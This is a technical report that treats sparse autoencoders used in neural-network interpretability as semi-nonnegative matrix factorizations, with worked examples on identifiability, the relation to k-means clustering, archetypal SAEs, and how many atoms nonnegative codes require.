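# Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization as a model of sparse autoencoders

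## Activations, dictionaries and nonnegative codes

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) approximates a matrix by the product of two others, one with entries of either sign and one with no negative entries. Ding, Li and Jordan introduced it for data of mixed sign in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2008). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those states into parts that a person can interpret. The two methods come from separate literatures, but the common kinds of SAE produce a factorization of the same form as semi-NMF. The connection is useful because the theory of matrix factorization gives conditions under which the data determine the factors uniquely, and people who interpret an SAE's parts want to know whether a different set would have been equally good.

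### Activations as sparse sums

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of d numbers, called an activation. A language model produces one per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). The individual coordinates of an activation, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual alternative is to look for directions in activation space, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, and the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version of the hypothesis, the whole activation is approximately a weighted sum of such feature directions, with weights that depend on the input.

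According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may represent more features than the d dimensions of its activations. At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal, so some features must overlap. But high-dimensional spaces contain many more directions that are nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps cause little interference if only a few features are active on any one input. The model therefore includes sparsity, which here means that few features are active at once, even though the activation itself may have no zero entries.

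Neither hypothesis is established for large language models. Linear probes and steering along single directions work well enough to support the weaker claim that some concepts have linear representations, but Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples to the linear hypothesis. They add that neurons can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so such neurons are weak evidence for superposition. Their statement of the linear hypothesis also allows negative weights, whereas most SAEs add the assumption that a feature can only be absent or present to a positive degree.

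### Four factorizations

Let the n activations be the columns of a d-by-n matrix X. The model is

X ≈ DZ + b,

where the m columns of D are the atoms, each column of Z is the code of one activation, and b is a bias vector added to every column. A row of Z is a latent. "Feature" stays reserved for whatever variable the network itself represents, which a latent may or may not match. Several older methods fit the same product under different constraints, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats many of the methods for finding concepts in networks as cases of this one problem.

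| Model | Data X | Dictionary D | Codes Z | Number of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | either sign, mean subtracted | orthonormal atoms | either sign, dense | m ≤ d |
| Signed sparse coding | either sign | unit-length atoms | either sign, k-sparse | usually m > d |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries | no negative entries | usually m < d |
| Semi-NMF | either sign | either sign | no negative entries | usually m < d |

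A code is "k-sparse" if it has at most k nonzero entries. The table has no entry for sparsity under NMF or semi-NMF because neither imposes it. NMF codes often contain many zeros, but Hoyer points out in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* that this is a side effect the user cannot control. Semi-NMF codes may have no zeros. In a small example by Ding and colleagues, with seven data points and two atoms, all fourteen code entries are positive.

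NMF cannot represent negative activations, although it might seem a natural choice for interpretation because its parts only add. A product of two nonnegative matrices is nonnegative, so where X has an entry of −3, the closest NMF can get is 0. NMF suits activations taken directly after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but most other activations include negative values. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, choose semi-NMF because the activations inside the multilayer perceptron blocks of language models often have both signs. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a comparison of dictionary methods on vision models, replaces NMF with semi-NMF and a relative of it for the same reason. Adding a constant to X could make it nonnegative, but Barez and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure one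 is looking for.

NMF also makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of axes in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. No operation there singles out the neuron axes, so one could rotate the space and leave the relevant computation unchanged. A rotation R turns X into RX. Semi-NMF can represent the rotated data with atoms RD and the same codes Z, but the rotation can give the dictionary negative entries, which NMF forbids.

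### From input to reconstruction

An SAE has to compute its codes with a fixed function, the encoder. In the ReLU version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder subtracts b from an activation x, multiplies by an m-by-d matrix W and adds a second bias c. The result is a vector of m pre-activations,

a = W(x − b) + c.

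A nonlinearity σ sets most entries of a to zero and gives the code z = σ(a). The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. Some SAEs don't subtract b before encoding, which makes no difference as long as c is free, because c can absorb the term −Wb. The b in the decoder does matter, because it is the starting point of the nonnegative sums.

Training adjusts W, D and the biases by gradient descent on a large sample of activations, so as to reduce

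‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

in which S penalizes codes that are not sparse and λ sets the price. These models can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4.

Three choices of σ are common. Applied to one pre-activation a, or in the last case to the whole vector, they are:

- ReLU(a) = max(a, 0).
- JumpReLU(a) = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise, with a learned threshold θ > 0 for each latent.
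- TopK(a) keeps the k largest entries of the vector and sets the rest to 0.

For the pre-activations (1.5, 0.3, −0.2, −2), ReLU returns (1.5, 0.3, 0, 0), and JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 returns (1.5, 0, 0, 0). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that the threshold is meant to remove small positive pre-activations that occur when the feature is absent. A ReLU encoder can remove them only by lowering its bias c, which makes it underestimate the latent whenever the feature is present.

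Both of these functions give nonnegative codes for every possible input. TopK does not. With k = 3 it returns (1.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0) for the same vector, and a negative entry survives. Gao and colleagues therefore apply a ReLU as well in their code, and they report that it leaves the training curves indistinguishable, because for reasonable k the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. A TopK code is thus nonnegative by construction with the extra ReLU, and nearly always nonnegative in practice without it. (With the ReLU included, each of the three functions is also a proximal operator: it sends a to the best compromise between staying close to a and paying some penalty on the code.)

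The sparsity penalty S also varies between types of SAE. ReLU SAEs usually use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the entries when codes are nonnegative. JumpReLU SAEs count the nonzero entries, and TopK SAEs need no penalty because k already fixes the sparsity. Halving every code and doubling every atom halves the L1 penalty but doesn't change the reconstruction or the number of active latents. The standard way to prevent this is to hold every atom at unit length.

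If the columns of Z are the codes of all n activations, a trained SAE with nonnegative codes is a semi-NMF of X with b subtracted from each column. A semi-NMF is not always an SAE, because it can use any nonnegative codes, while an SAE can use only those its encoder is able to produce. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, count this restriction among the obstacles to a theory of SAEs, since finding the best sparse code is hard even for a known dictionary, and a one-layer encoder may not be expressive enough to do it. The encoder makes it faster to code a new activation, which takes one pass through the encoder instead of a new optimization.

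### One matrix, two factorizations

A case small enough to work by hand, with b = 0, has two dimensions and four activations:

```
X = [  2  -1   3   0 ]
    [ -1   2   0   3 ]
```

Take the first two columns as atoms, d₁ = (2, −1) and d₂ = (−1, 2). The third column is 2d₁ + d₂ = (4 − 1, −2 + 2) = (3, 0), and the fourth is d₁ + 2d₂ = (2 − 2, −1 + 4) = (0, 3). So X = DZ exactly, with

```
D = [  2  -1 ]      Z = [ 1  0  2  1 ]
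    [ -1   2 ]          [ 0  1  1  2 ]
```

Now keep d₁ and replace the second atom by d₂ − d₁ = (−3, 3). Every unit of the new atom brings an unwanted −d₁ with it, and the first latent can make up for that by rising by the value of the second:

```
D' = [  2  -3 ]     Z' = [ 1  1  3  3 ]
     [ -1   3 ]          [ 0  1  1  2 ]
```

The last column, for instance, is 3(2, −1) + 2(−3, 3) = (0, 3), as before. Both factorizations are exact and have nonnegative codes, but they decompose the data differently. The second activation contains only d₂ in the first factorization but is a mixture of two atoms in the second, where the first latent is active for every activation. A change like this, which adds a multiple of one latent to another and adjusts the dictionary to compensate, is called a shear.

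The nonnegativity constraint in semi-NMF excludes some factorizations that PCA and signed sparse coding allow. For example, negating both d₂ and the second row of Z would leave the product X unchanged, but the new Z would have negative entries.

Choosing the sparser of the two factorizations above would select the one with Z, which has two zeros, over the one with Z′, which has one. Sparsity is a risky criterion, though, if the number of atoms is not fixed. With m = 4, every column of X can be its own atom, and each code then has a single nonzero entry. No exact factorization of this X is sparser or less informative. Gao and colleagues similarly observe that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly but would have no interesting structure.

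### What it means to be identifiable

Some differences between factorizations are harmless. The order of the latents is arbitrary, and one can always multiply a latent by a positive number and divide its atom by the same number. A factorization is identifiable, or unique, if the data and the stated criterion determine it up to these two changes. In symbols, any other factorization (D′, Z′) that meets the constraints and scores as well must satisfy

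Z′ = PΛZ and D′ = DΛ⁻¹Pᵀ,

where P is a permutation matrix and Λ is diagonal with positive entries. The shear in the example is not of this form, so semi-NMF with no further criterion does not identify the factors of that X.

Nelson and colleagues use a statistical version of the idea. They ask whether two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data end up with approximately the same decoder and codes, up to a reordering that may also flip signs (a signed permutation). They allow sign flips because their proposed model permits negative codes. They also prove that the dictionary can be perfectly stable while the codes are not. For example, in a toy dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) can be coded as either (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1).

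Real SAEs fall well short of this standard. Barez and colleagues report that when only the random seed of the training run changes, often fewer than half of the features stay the same, and that frequent and semantically clear features are the most stable. This instability could arise because the criterion has several best solutions, or because training stops at different inferior solutions even though the best one is unique. A theory of uniqueness addresses only the first cause.

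"Identifiable" can also mean, more ambitiously, that the method recovers the true features assumed to have generated the activations. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, use a small example to show why the activations may not suffice. Suppose two symbols, u and v, each appear half of the time. Two different explanations fit these frequencies. In the first, two equally common concepts each produce their own symbol. In the second, a concept with probability 3/4 produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, while a rarer concept always produces v. Observing v identifies the concept with certainty in the first case, but leaves the two concepts equally likely in the second. Ruling out either explanation requires an assumption about how concepts generate activations.

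Recovery in this sense requires different runs to agree, because if two runs disagree, at most one of them can be correct. Agreement is far from sufficient, as PCA shows. When the variances along its components are distinct, PCA is unique up to sign, so every run returns the same directions. This uniqueness depends on requiring the components to be orthogonal, and there is no reason to expect a network's features to be orthogonal. In the benchmarks that Barez and colleagues review, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering models.

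No property of the factorization X ≈ DZ + b can establish whether the network uses a latent, because that is a causal question. Barez and colleagues propose three checks, all of which require experiments on the network: removing the latent should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the corresponding behavior, and its effects should be confined to that concept. A latent could fail these checks even if the factorization is unique, or pass them even if other factorizations are equally good.

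In the worked example, the condition Z ≥ 0 ruled out a reversed atom but allowed a shear. How much of the ambiguity in an SAE does this condition remove, and what must be resolved using sparsity, the spread of the codes, the encoder or an intervention on the network?

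## Semi-NMF as a relaxation of k-means clustering

Ding and colleagues arrived at semi-NMF through k-means clustering, which divides n points into a fixed number of clusters so as to minimize the sum of squared distances between each point and the mean of its cluster, called the centroid. (The k in "k-means" is the number of clusters, written m here, and is unrelated to the k in "k-sparse".) The usual algorithm assigns each point to its nearest centroid, recomputes the centroids, and repeats until nothing changes.

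To write k-means as a factorization, let the columns of D be the centroids. Column i of Z has a 1 in the row of the cluster that contains point i, and zeros elsewhere. The product of D with this column is the centroid of that cluster, so

‖X − DZ‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − d₍c(i)₎‖²,

where c(i) is the cluster of point i. Centroids can have entries of either sign and Z has no negative entries, so k-means is already a semi-NMF with severely restricted codes. Loosening the restriction can only lower the best achievable error.

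### Points, rays and a cone

The rows of this Z are orthogonal because no point belongs to two clusters. We can give them unit length without changing DZ by dividing each row by the square root of its cluster's size and multiplying the corresponding centroid by the same number. The resulting normalized indicator matrix satisfies ZZᵀ = I, and the nonzero entries within each row are equal. The problem is still k-means at this point.

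The first relaxation keeps ZZᵀ = I and Z ≥ 0 but lets the nonzero entries of a row differ. The inner product of two nonnegative rows is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. Each column of Z therefore still has at most one nonzero entry, but the reconstruction can now lie anywhere on the ray from the origin through the corresponding atom.

The second relaxation drops orthogonality, which leaves semi-NMF. A point can then use several atoms at once.

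| Codes allowed | Possible reconstructions | Meaning of an atom | Meaning of a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 per column | m points | Mean of a cluster | Which cluster |
| Nonnegative, orthonormal rows | m rays | Direction of a cluster | Which cluster, if any, and how far along its ray |
| Any nonnegative | The cone spanned by the atoms | A generator of the cone | How much of each atom |

The middle row includes "if any" because the best code for a point at more than 90 degrees to every atom is zero.

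### Orthogonal codes do not give k-means

Papers on semi-NMF often ignore the difference between the first two rows of the table. *A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (Trigeorgis, Bousmalis and colleagues, 2015) says that semi-NMF is equivalent to k-means when the codes are nonnegative and orthogonal, because each column then has only one positive entry. Ding and colleagues more carefully call the orthogonal problem a relaxation of k-means in their theorem, but the last step of their proof treats the two problems as identical.

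Semi-NMF can achieve a lower error than k-means even on two points. With a single cluster, the points (1, 0) and (3, 0) have centroid (2, 0). Each point is at distance 1 from it, so k-means has squared error 2. The code (1, 3)/√10, which is nonnegative and has unit length, reproduces both points exactly when multiplied by the atom (√10, 0), so the semi-NMF error is 0.

The same numbers show where the proof fails. When ZZᵀ = I, the best dictionary is XZᵀ, and the error is the total squared length of the data, here 10, minus the trace of ZXᵀXZᵀ. Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing this trace. The normalized indicator (1, 1)/√2 gives a trace of 8, while (1, 3)/√10, which is not an indicator, gives 10. To get k-means, the maximization must be restricted to normalized indicator matrices.

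k-means and orthogonal codes can differ in how they group points as well as in their error. If we add a third point, (0, 1), to (1, 0) and (3, 0) and allow two clusters, k-means groups (1, 0) with (0, 1) for an error of 1, because grouping it with (3, 0) would give an error of 2. Orthogonal codes group (1, 0) with (3, 0) for an error of 0, because those two points lie on the same ray from the origin.

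Pompili, Gillis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering*, identify the clustering problem that orthogonal codes do solve. For nonnegative data, it is to choose clusters and unit-length atoms that maximize

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between point i and its atom. Their derivation uses nonnegative data to make sure that no cosine is negative. It carries over to data of mixed sign if one counts negative cosines as zero. The problem resembles spherical k-means, which maximizes the plain sum of the cosines, but long vectors carry more weight here. Pompili and colleagues recommend it when a point's length should not affect its cluster and longer points are more reliable. They tested this on synthetic clusters whose points were random multiples of a centroid plus noise of fixed size, and orthogonal codes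 recovered the clusters more accurately than either kind of k-means.

The problems are still close enough that algorithms for weighted k-means can be used for NMF with orthogonal codes. *Approximation Algorithms for Orthogonal Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2021) proves that a method guaranteed to come within a factor r of the best weighted k-means solution yields a method guaranteed to come within a factor 2r of the best solution to this NMF problem.

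### What is left of membership

Without orthogonality, people usually read the codes as soft memberships, in which a point belongs to several clusters to different degrees. *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (Türkmen, 2015) describes the resulting dense codes as undesirable when the aim is to interpret clusters. On the seven datasets Ding and colleagues tried, 82% to 99.9% of the semi-NMF code entries were nonzero.

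One can still recover a hard clustering by assigning each point to the latent with the largest entry, and the result can be good. Semi-NMF matched the known classes better than k-means by 2 to 14 percentage points on six of the datasets. (The seventh comparison is hard to use, because it gives k-means an accuracy of 0.42 on a problem with two classes. Accuracy there is measured under the best matching of clusters to classes, so it cannot fall below 0.5.)

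But which entry of a code is largest depends on how the latents are scaled. If we double the second latent and halve its atom, the code (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 1.0) and the point changes cluster. Fixing the length of the atoms prevents this, but it does not rule out the shear in the previous section's worked example, which turned a pure member of one cluster, with code (0, 1), into an equal mixture.

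Semi-NMF atoms are harder to interpret as centroids unless something else ties them to the data. An accurate fit needs a cone wide enough to contain the data, so the atoms move toward the edge of the data or beyond it, while a centroid lies in the middle of its cluster. In Ding and colleagues' seven-point example, semi-NMF and k-means produce the same two clusters, but with all columns scaled to unit length, the matrix of semi-NMF atoms is at distance 0.53 from the matrix of centroids.

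### SAEs as overlapping ray clusters

A TopK SAE with k = 1 belongs in the middle row of the table, except that its rays start at b instead of the origin. The encoder keeps one latent j, and the reconstruction b + zⱼdⱼ lies on that latent's ray. Two activations in the same direction from b fit the same ray however far apart they are, so a latent represents a direction with a variable strength, and would represent a centroid only if its coefficient were fixed.

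If the atoms have unit length, W = Dᵀ and c = 0, then the pre-activation aⱼ is the projection of x − b onto atom j, and the largest positive pre-activation identifies the nearest ray. Training can move W and c away from these values, and the encoder may then assign some activations to a ray that is not the nearest.

The signed counterpart keeps the pre-activation with the largest absolute value, along with its sign. Each atom then covers a whole line through b, so activations on opposite sides of b can share one latent instead of the two they need with nonnegative codes.

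With larger k, an activation's reconstruction can combine up to k atoms and lies in the cone they span. The activations that use a given latent still form a cluster, but the clusters overlap. For example, a token might belong to one cluster for French and another for legal language. A thousand latents with k = 2 allow 499,500 pairs. When k reaches m, TopK no longer removes anything, and with the extra ReLU the codes are those of semi-NMF, apart from the limits of the encoder. Sparse codes also make membership easier to define, because positive rescaling never changes whether a latent is active.

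### Atoms built from data

To bring the atoms back toward centroids, Ding and colleagues also proposed convex-NMF, which requires every atom to be a convex combination of data points, meaning a weighted average with nonnegative weights. The model is

X ≈ XWZ, with W ≥ 0 and Z ≥ 0,

where W (n by m, and unrelated to an SAE's encoder matrix) contains the weights. In the seven-point example this reduces the distance from the centroids to 0.08, while the reconstruction error rises from 0.279 to 0.309. The codes also become sparser, with 49% to 64% of entries nonzero across the seven datasets. Ding and colleagues explain this by noting that WZ has to approximate the identity matrix, and that the best nonnegative approximations of a given rank consist of columns of the identity, which are as sparse as possible.

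The restriction can rule out a sheared solution. In the worked example, the atoms (2, −1) and (−1, 2) are activations, so convex-NMF allows them. It excludes the sheared atom (−3, 3), which is not a nonnegative combination of the four activations. The first pair is the only exact solution with two atoms, because the atoms must lie inside the cone of the data and together generate the whole cone.

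This works because two of the activations contain a single atom each. If only the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) were available, convex-NMF would return those two mixtures as its atoms and could not recover the original pair. A language model's activations may combine many features at once, so convex-NMF could also fail to recover a feature that never occurs alone.

The archetypal SAE applies a similar restriction to an SAE's dictionary. A weight for every activation would be unaffordable with hundreds of millions of them, so *Archetypal SAE* first summarizes the activations by k-means, using 32,000 centroids in its main experiments. With these centroids as the columns of a fixed matrix C, the dictionary is

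D = CW + Λ.

The columns of W are nonnegative and sum to 1. The strict version sets Λ to zero, and the relaxed version lets each atom move a small distance δ away from the convex hull of the centroids (the set of all their weighted averages). Training adjusts W and Λ, and the encoder can come from any ordinary SAE.

*Archetypal SAE* reports a large gain in stability. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, it matched the atoms of different runs one to one and averaged their cosine similarities. A TopK SAE scored 0.542 and the relaxed archetypal SAE 0.927, with almost the same reconstruction quality (89.5% and 89.3% of variance explained). Convex-NMF scored 0.933 but explained only 55%. Semi-NMF, which has no convex-hull restriction, scored 0.925, so a high score evidently does not require the restriction.

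Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the gain to initialization. The archetypal SAE initializes W as the identity, so its initial atoms are the k-means centroids, and two runs that share the centroids start with identical dictionaries. To separate this effect from that of the restriction, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same initial dictionary. In their results below, distance is one minus the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, and R² is the share of variance explained. Pythia-160m is a small language model.

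| SAE and initial dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | R², Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, k-means | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone gives more agreement between runs and better reconstruction than the archetypal SAE. In a further test on Pythia-160m, both kinds of SAE started from random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from each atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.17 for TopK and 0.35 for the archetypal SAE, so the restriction slowed convergence. These experiments cover one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings, and Brzozowski and Chung allow that the restriction might help elsewhere. Still, the results are strong evidence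 against interpreting the original scores as convergence to a common solution.

There is also a geometric reason to expect little from the restriction when the activations have mean zero. The origin then lies inside their convex hull, so the hull contains a short vector in every direction that the data span. The restriction therefore limits an atom's length but not its direction, and a TopK SAE can make up for a short atom with a large coefficient. In the worked example, subtracting the mean (1, 1) from the four activations brings back the excluded direction, because (−1.5, 1.5), a multiple of (−3, 3), is halfway between two of the centered points. *Archetypal SAE* proves a stability bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect more from the restriction, since it still allows the dictionaries from two runs on the same data to differ by 2√m times the norm of the whole data matrix.

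Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, add that studies of SAE consistency differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training, so it is unclear whether the reported gains, including those of archetypal SAEs, would hold under matched settings. Their method leaves the atoms free and replaces the encoder with a separate optimization of each nonnegative code. This amounts to semi-NMF with a bias, a sparsity penalty and a penalty on similar atoms that are active together. Across four vision and language settings, it improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for codes over the average of six kinds of SAE, which did not include the archetypal SAE.

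## How many atoms nonnegative codes need

If X has rank r, its columns span an r-dimensional space, and r linearly independent atoms in that space can reconstruct every column with signed codes. Semi-NMF requires nonnegative codes, which limit reconstructions to the cone that the atoms span, so the same r atoms cover only part of the space. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that r + 1 atoms are always enough to reconstruct every column with nonnegative codes.

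The semi-nonnegative rank of X is the smallest number of atoms m for which an exact factorization X = DZ with Z ≥ 0 exists. If the model has a bias b, X here means the activations minus b. The semi-nonnegative rank is at least r, the rank of X, because a product with m atoms has rank at most m.

### One extra atom

Start from any factorization X = AB with r atoms a₁, …, aᵣ and signed codes. Append the atom

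a₀ = −(a₁ + … + aᵣ).

The r + 1 atoms now sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all r + 1 coefficients of a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Give the new atom a coefficient of zero to begin with, and then raise each code by the size of its most negative entry:

zⱼ = (bⱼ, 0) + tⱼ(1, …, 1), with tⱼ = max(0, −minᵢ bᵢⱼ).

No entry of zⱼ is negative, and Dzⱼ still equals xⱼ. The semi-nonnegative rank is therefore either r or r + 1.

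Gillis and Kumar show with a small example that the extra atom can be necessary:

```
X = [ 1  0  -1 ]
    [ 0  1  -1 ]
```

The rank is 2. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the first two atoms, the signed code of each column is the column itself, and the construction appends the atom (−1, −1). The third column has signed code (−1, −1), so the shift is t = 1 and the new code is (−1, −1, 0) + (1, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 1). The same three atoms can reconstruct any other point in the plane. For (2, −3), the shift is 3 and the code is (5, 0, 3), which gives 5(1, 0) + 3(−1, −1) = (2, −3). Two atoms are not enough, because nonnegative combinations of the three columns fill the whole plane, while two atoms can generate at most a wedge narrower than 180 degrees.

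The result also applies to approximate factorizations. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best approximation of any chosen rank when codes can have either sign. Applying the construction to the best approximation of rank m − 1 produces a semi-NMF with m atoms and the same error. The best semi-NMF with m atoms is therefore at least as accurate as the best signed factorization with m − 1 atoms, but it is much harder to find.

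### When r atoms are enough

Gillis and Kumar also determine which matrices need the extra atom. The semi-nonnegative rank stays at r exactly when all nonzero columns lie strictly inside one half-space, meaning that some vector v satisfies v·xⱼ > 0 for every nonzero xⱼ. (Zero columns don't matter because the zero code reconstructs them.)

Suppose first that r atoms suffice. They must be linearly independent, so there is a vector v with v·dₖ = 1 for every atom. Then v·xⱼ is the sum of the entries of zⱼ, which is positive unless xⱼ is zero.

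Conversely, suppose such a v exists. We can assume v lies in the span of the columns, because any component orthogonal to that span doesn't affect the inner products. We rescale each nonzero column by a positive factor so that v·xⱼ = 1, which doesn't change which cones contain it. The rescaled points lie in a flat slice of dimension r − 1, so a large enough simplex with r corners (a segment, triangle, tetrahedron and so on) contains them. Its corners can serve as the r atoms.

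The first worked example in this report, with columns (2, −1), (−1, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3), passes the test with v = (1, 1). The slice is the line where the coordinates sum to 1, and the rescaled columns are (2, −1), (−1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest segment containing them has the original atoms, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), as its endpoints. A longer segment, such as the one from (3, −2) to (−2, 3), gives another exact factorization.

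The word "strictly" matters, as the columns (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) show. They lie in the upper half-plane, but the first two are on its edge, so an exact factorization needs three atoms. Two atoms can make the error arbitrarily small but never zero, so no best factorization with two atoms exists. For example, the atoms (1, δ) and (−1, δ) give a squared error of 2δ², which approaches zero as δ shrinks, while the code of the third column, (1/(2δ), 1/(2δ)), grows without limit.

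Data with no negative entries always pass the test, with v = (1, …, 1), and their best low-rank approximations usually pass it too. When an approximation passes, a change of coordinates turns the SVD into an optimal semi-NMF with the same error. Gillis and Kumar therefore ask what semi-NMF adds for such data without further structure such as sparse codes. The question applies to activations taken directly after a ReLU, since they have no negative entries.

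Lu (2025), in *A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, incorrectly claims that m atoms with nonnegative codes can also match the best rank-m approximation for data of mixed sign. The columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) have rank 3, but three atoms with nonnegative codes cannot reproduce them, because the columns sum to zero and so no v has a positive inner product with all four. Lu's algorithm measures its atoms from a shifted origin but omits the shift when it computes the codes.

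### Random directions

How likely are n points to lie in one half-space by chance? J. G. Wendel answered this in 1962 for independent random points whose distribution is symmetric about the origin and has a density. In d dimensions the probability is

2^−(n−1) · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n − 1. This is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 flips of a fair coin.

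*From bocce to positivity* (Morrison, 2013) gives a short derivation for the plane. If the points lie in a half-plane, exactly one of them has all the others within the 180 degrees counterclockwise from it. Each point has this property with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the n points lie in a half-plane with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹. For 10 points this is 10/512, or about 2%.

In higher dimensions the probability is exactly one half at n = 2d and falls steeply after that. With d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the probability is already below 10⁻⁵⁰ at n = 2,304. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) finds the same sharp transition near n = 2d for some discrete distributions, so the transition does not require a density. Researchers train SAEs on millions or billions of activations, so if activations were symmetric about the origin, nonnegative codes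 would almost certainly need the extra atom.

### Activations with a large mean

Real activations can be far from symmetric. If every activation x is closer to the mean μ than the origin is, then μ·x > 0 for all of them, and μ defines the half-space. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) normalized each activation and measured γ, the ratio of the mean's length to the root-mean-square distance of activations from the mean. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, they found values as different as below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for the protein model AlphaFold3.

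By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction 1/γ² of activations can be as far from the mean as the origin is. For γ = 15, that is 0.4%. This makes it plausible that the activations lie in a half-space but doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem's condition must hold for every column and a few stray activations can violate it. A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out a half-space either, since deviations perpendicular to the mean don't change an activation's dot product with the mean. A linear program can determine whether a half-space exists for a particular dataset by searching for a v with v·xⱼ ≥ 1 for all nonzero columns.

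The half-space condition becomes harder to meet as the number of samples grows. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) gives a bound for the case where every half-space with the origin on its boundary contains at least a fraction α of the distribution. The convex hull of 3d/α independent samples then contains the origin with probability above 1 − 2⁻ᵈ, and when it does, the samples cannot all lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. For d = 768 and α = 0.1%, about 2.3 million samples are enough. With as many samples as SAE training uses, uncentered activations therefore have semi-nonnegative rank r only if there is a direction along which almost none of them have a negative component.

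Once we subtract the mean, the semi-nonnegative rank of the data is always one more than its ordinary rank, unless every column is zero. This is because the centered columns sum to zero, so their inner products with any v also sum to zero and cannot all be positive. In the worked example, subtracting (1, 1) gives (1, −2), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Two atoms fit the original columns exactly, but the centered columns need three, for instance (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with codes (3, 0, 2), (0, 3, 2), (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1).

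Simon and colleagues recommend starting the SAE bias b at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations. If no activation lies at the median, the unit vectors pointing from it to the activations sum to zero, so they again cannot all lie in one open half-space.

When the data are centered, the origin lies inside their convex hull, which was also the problem for the archetypal SAE's restriction. Nonnegative combinations of the data therefore fill the whole space they span. Any dictionary that reconstructs all the data exactly with nonnegative codes must have a cone that contains this whole space, so it can also reconstruct points unlike anything the network produces.

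### Two atoms for every signed one

There is a simpler way to make codes nonnegative, which uses more atoms. Split the signed codes B into B₊ = max(B, 0) and B₋ = max(−B, 0), so that B = B₊ − B₋. Then

AB = [A, −A] · [B₊ ; B₋],

where the semicolon means that B₊ is stacked on top of B₋. The dictionary contains each original atom and its negative, 2r atoms in all. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the point (2, −3) has the code (2, 0, 0, 3).

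The split uses many more atoms than the r + 1 construction, but it preserves sparsity. Each nonzero entry of the signed code becomes one nonzero entry of the new code, with the same absolute value. The r + 1 construction adds t to every entry, including the zeros.

| | r + 1 construction | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | r + 1 | 2r |
| Nonnegative code for (2, −3) | (5, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0, 3) |
| Active latents for a k-sparse signed code with a negative entry | r, if no other entry ties for the minimum | k |

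The difference is large at realistic sizes. For example, if there are 768 orthogonal unit-length atoms and an activation equals −3 times the first, the split represents it with one active latent and an L1 norm of 3. The r + 1 construction gives the other 767 original atoms a coefficient of 3 each and also uses the extra atom, so 768 latents are active. If the extra atom also has unit length, the L1 norm is about 2,384.

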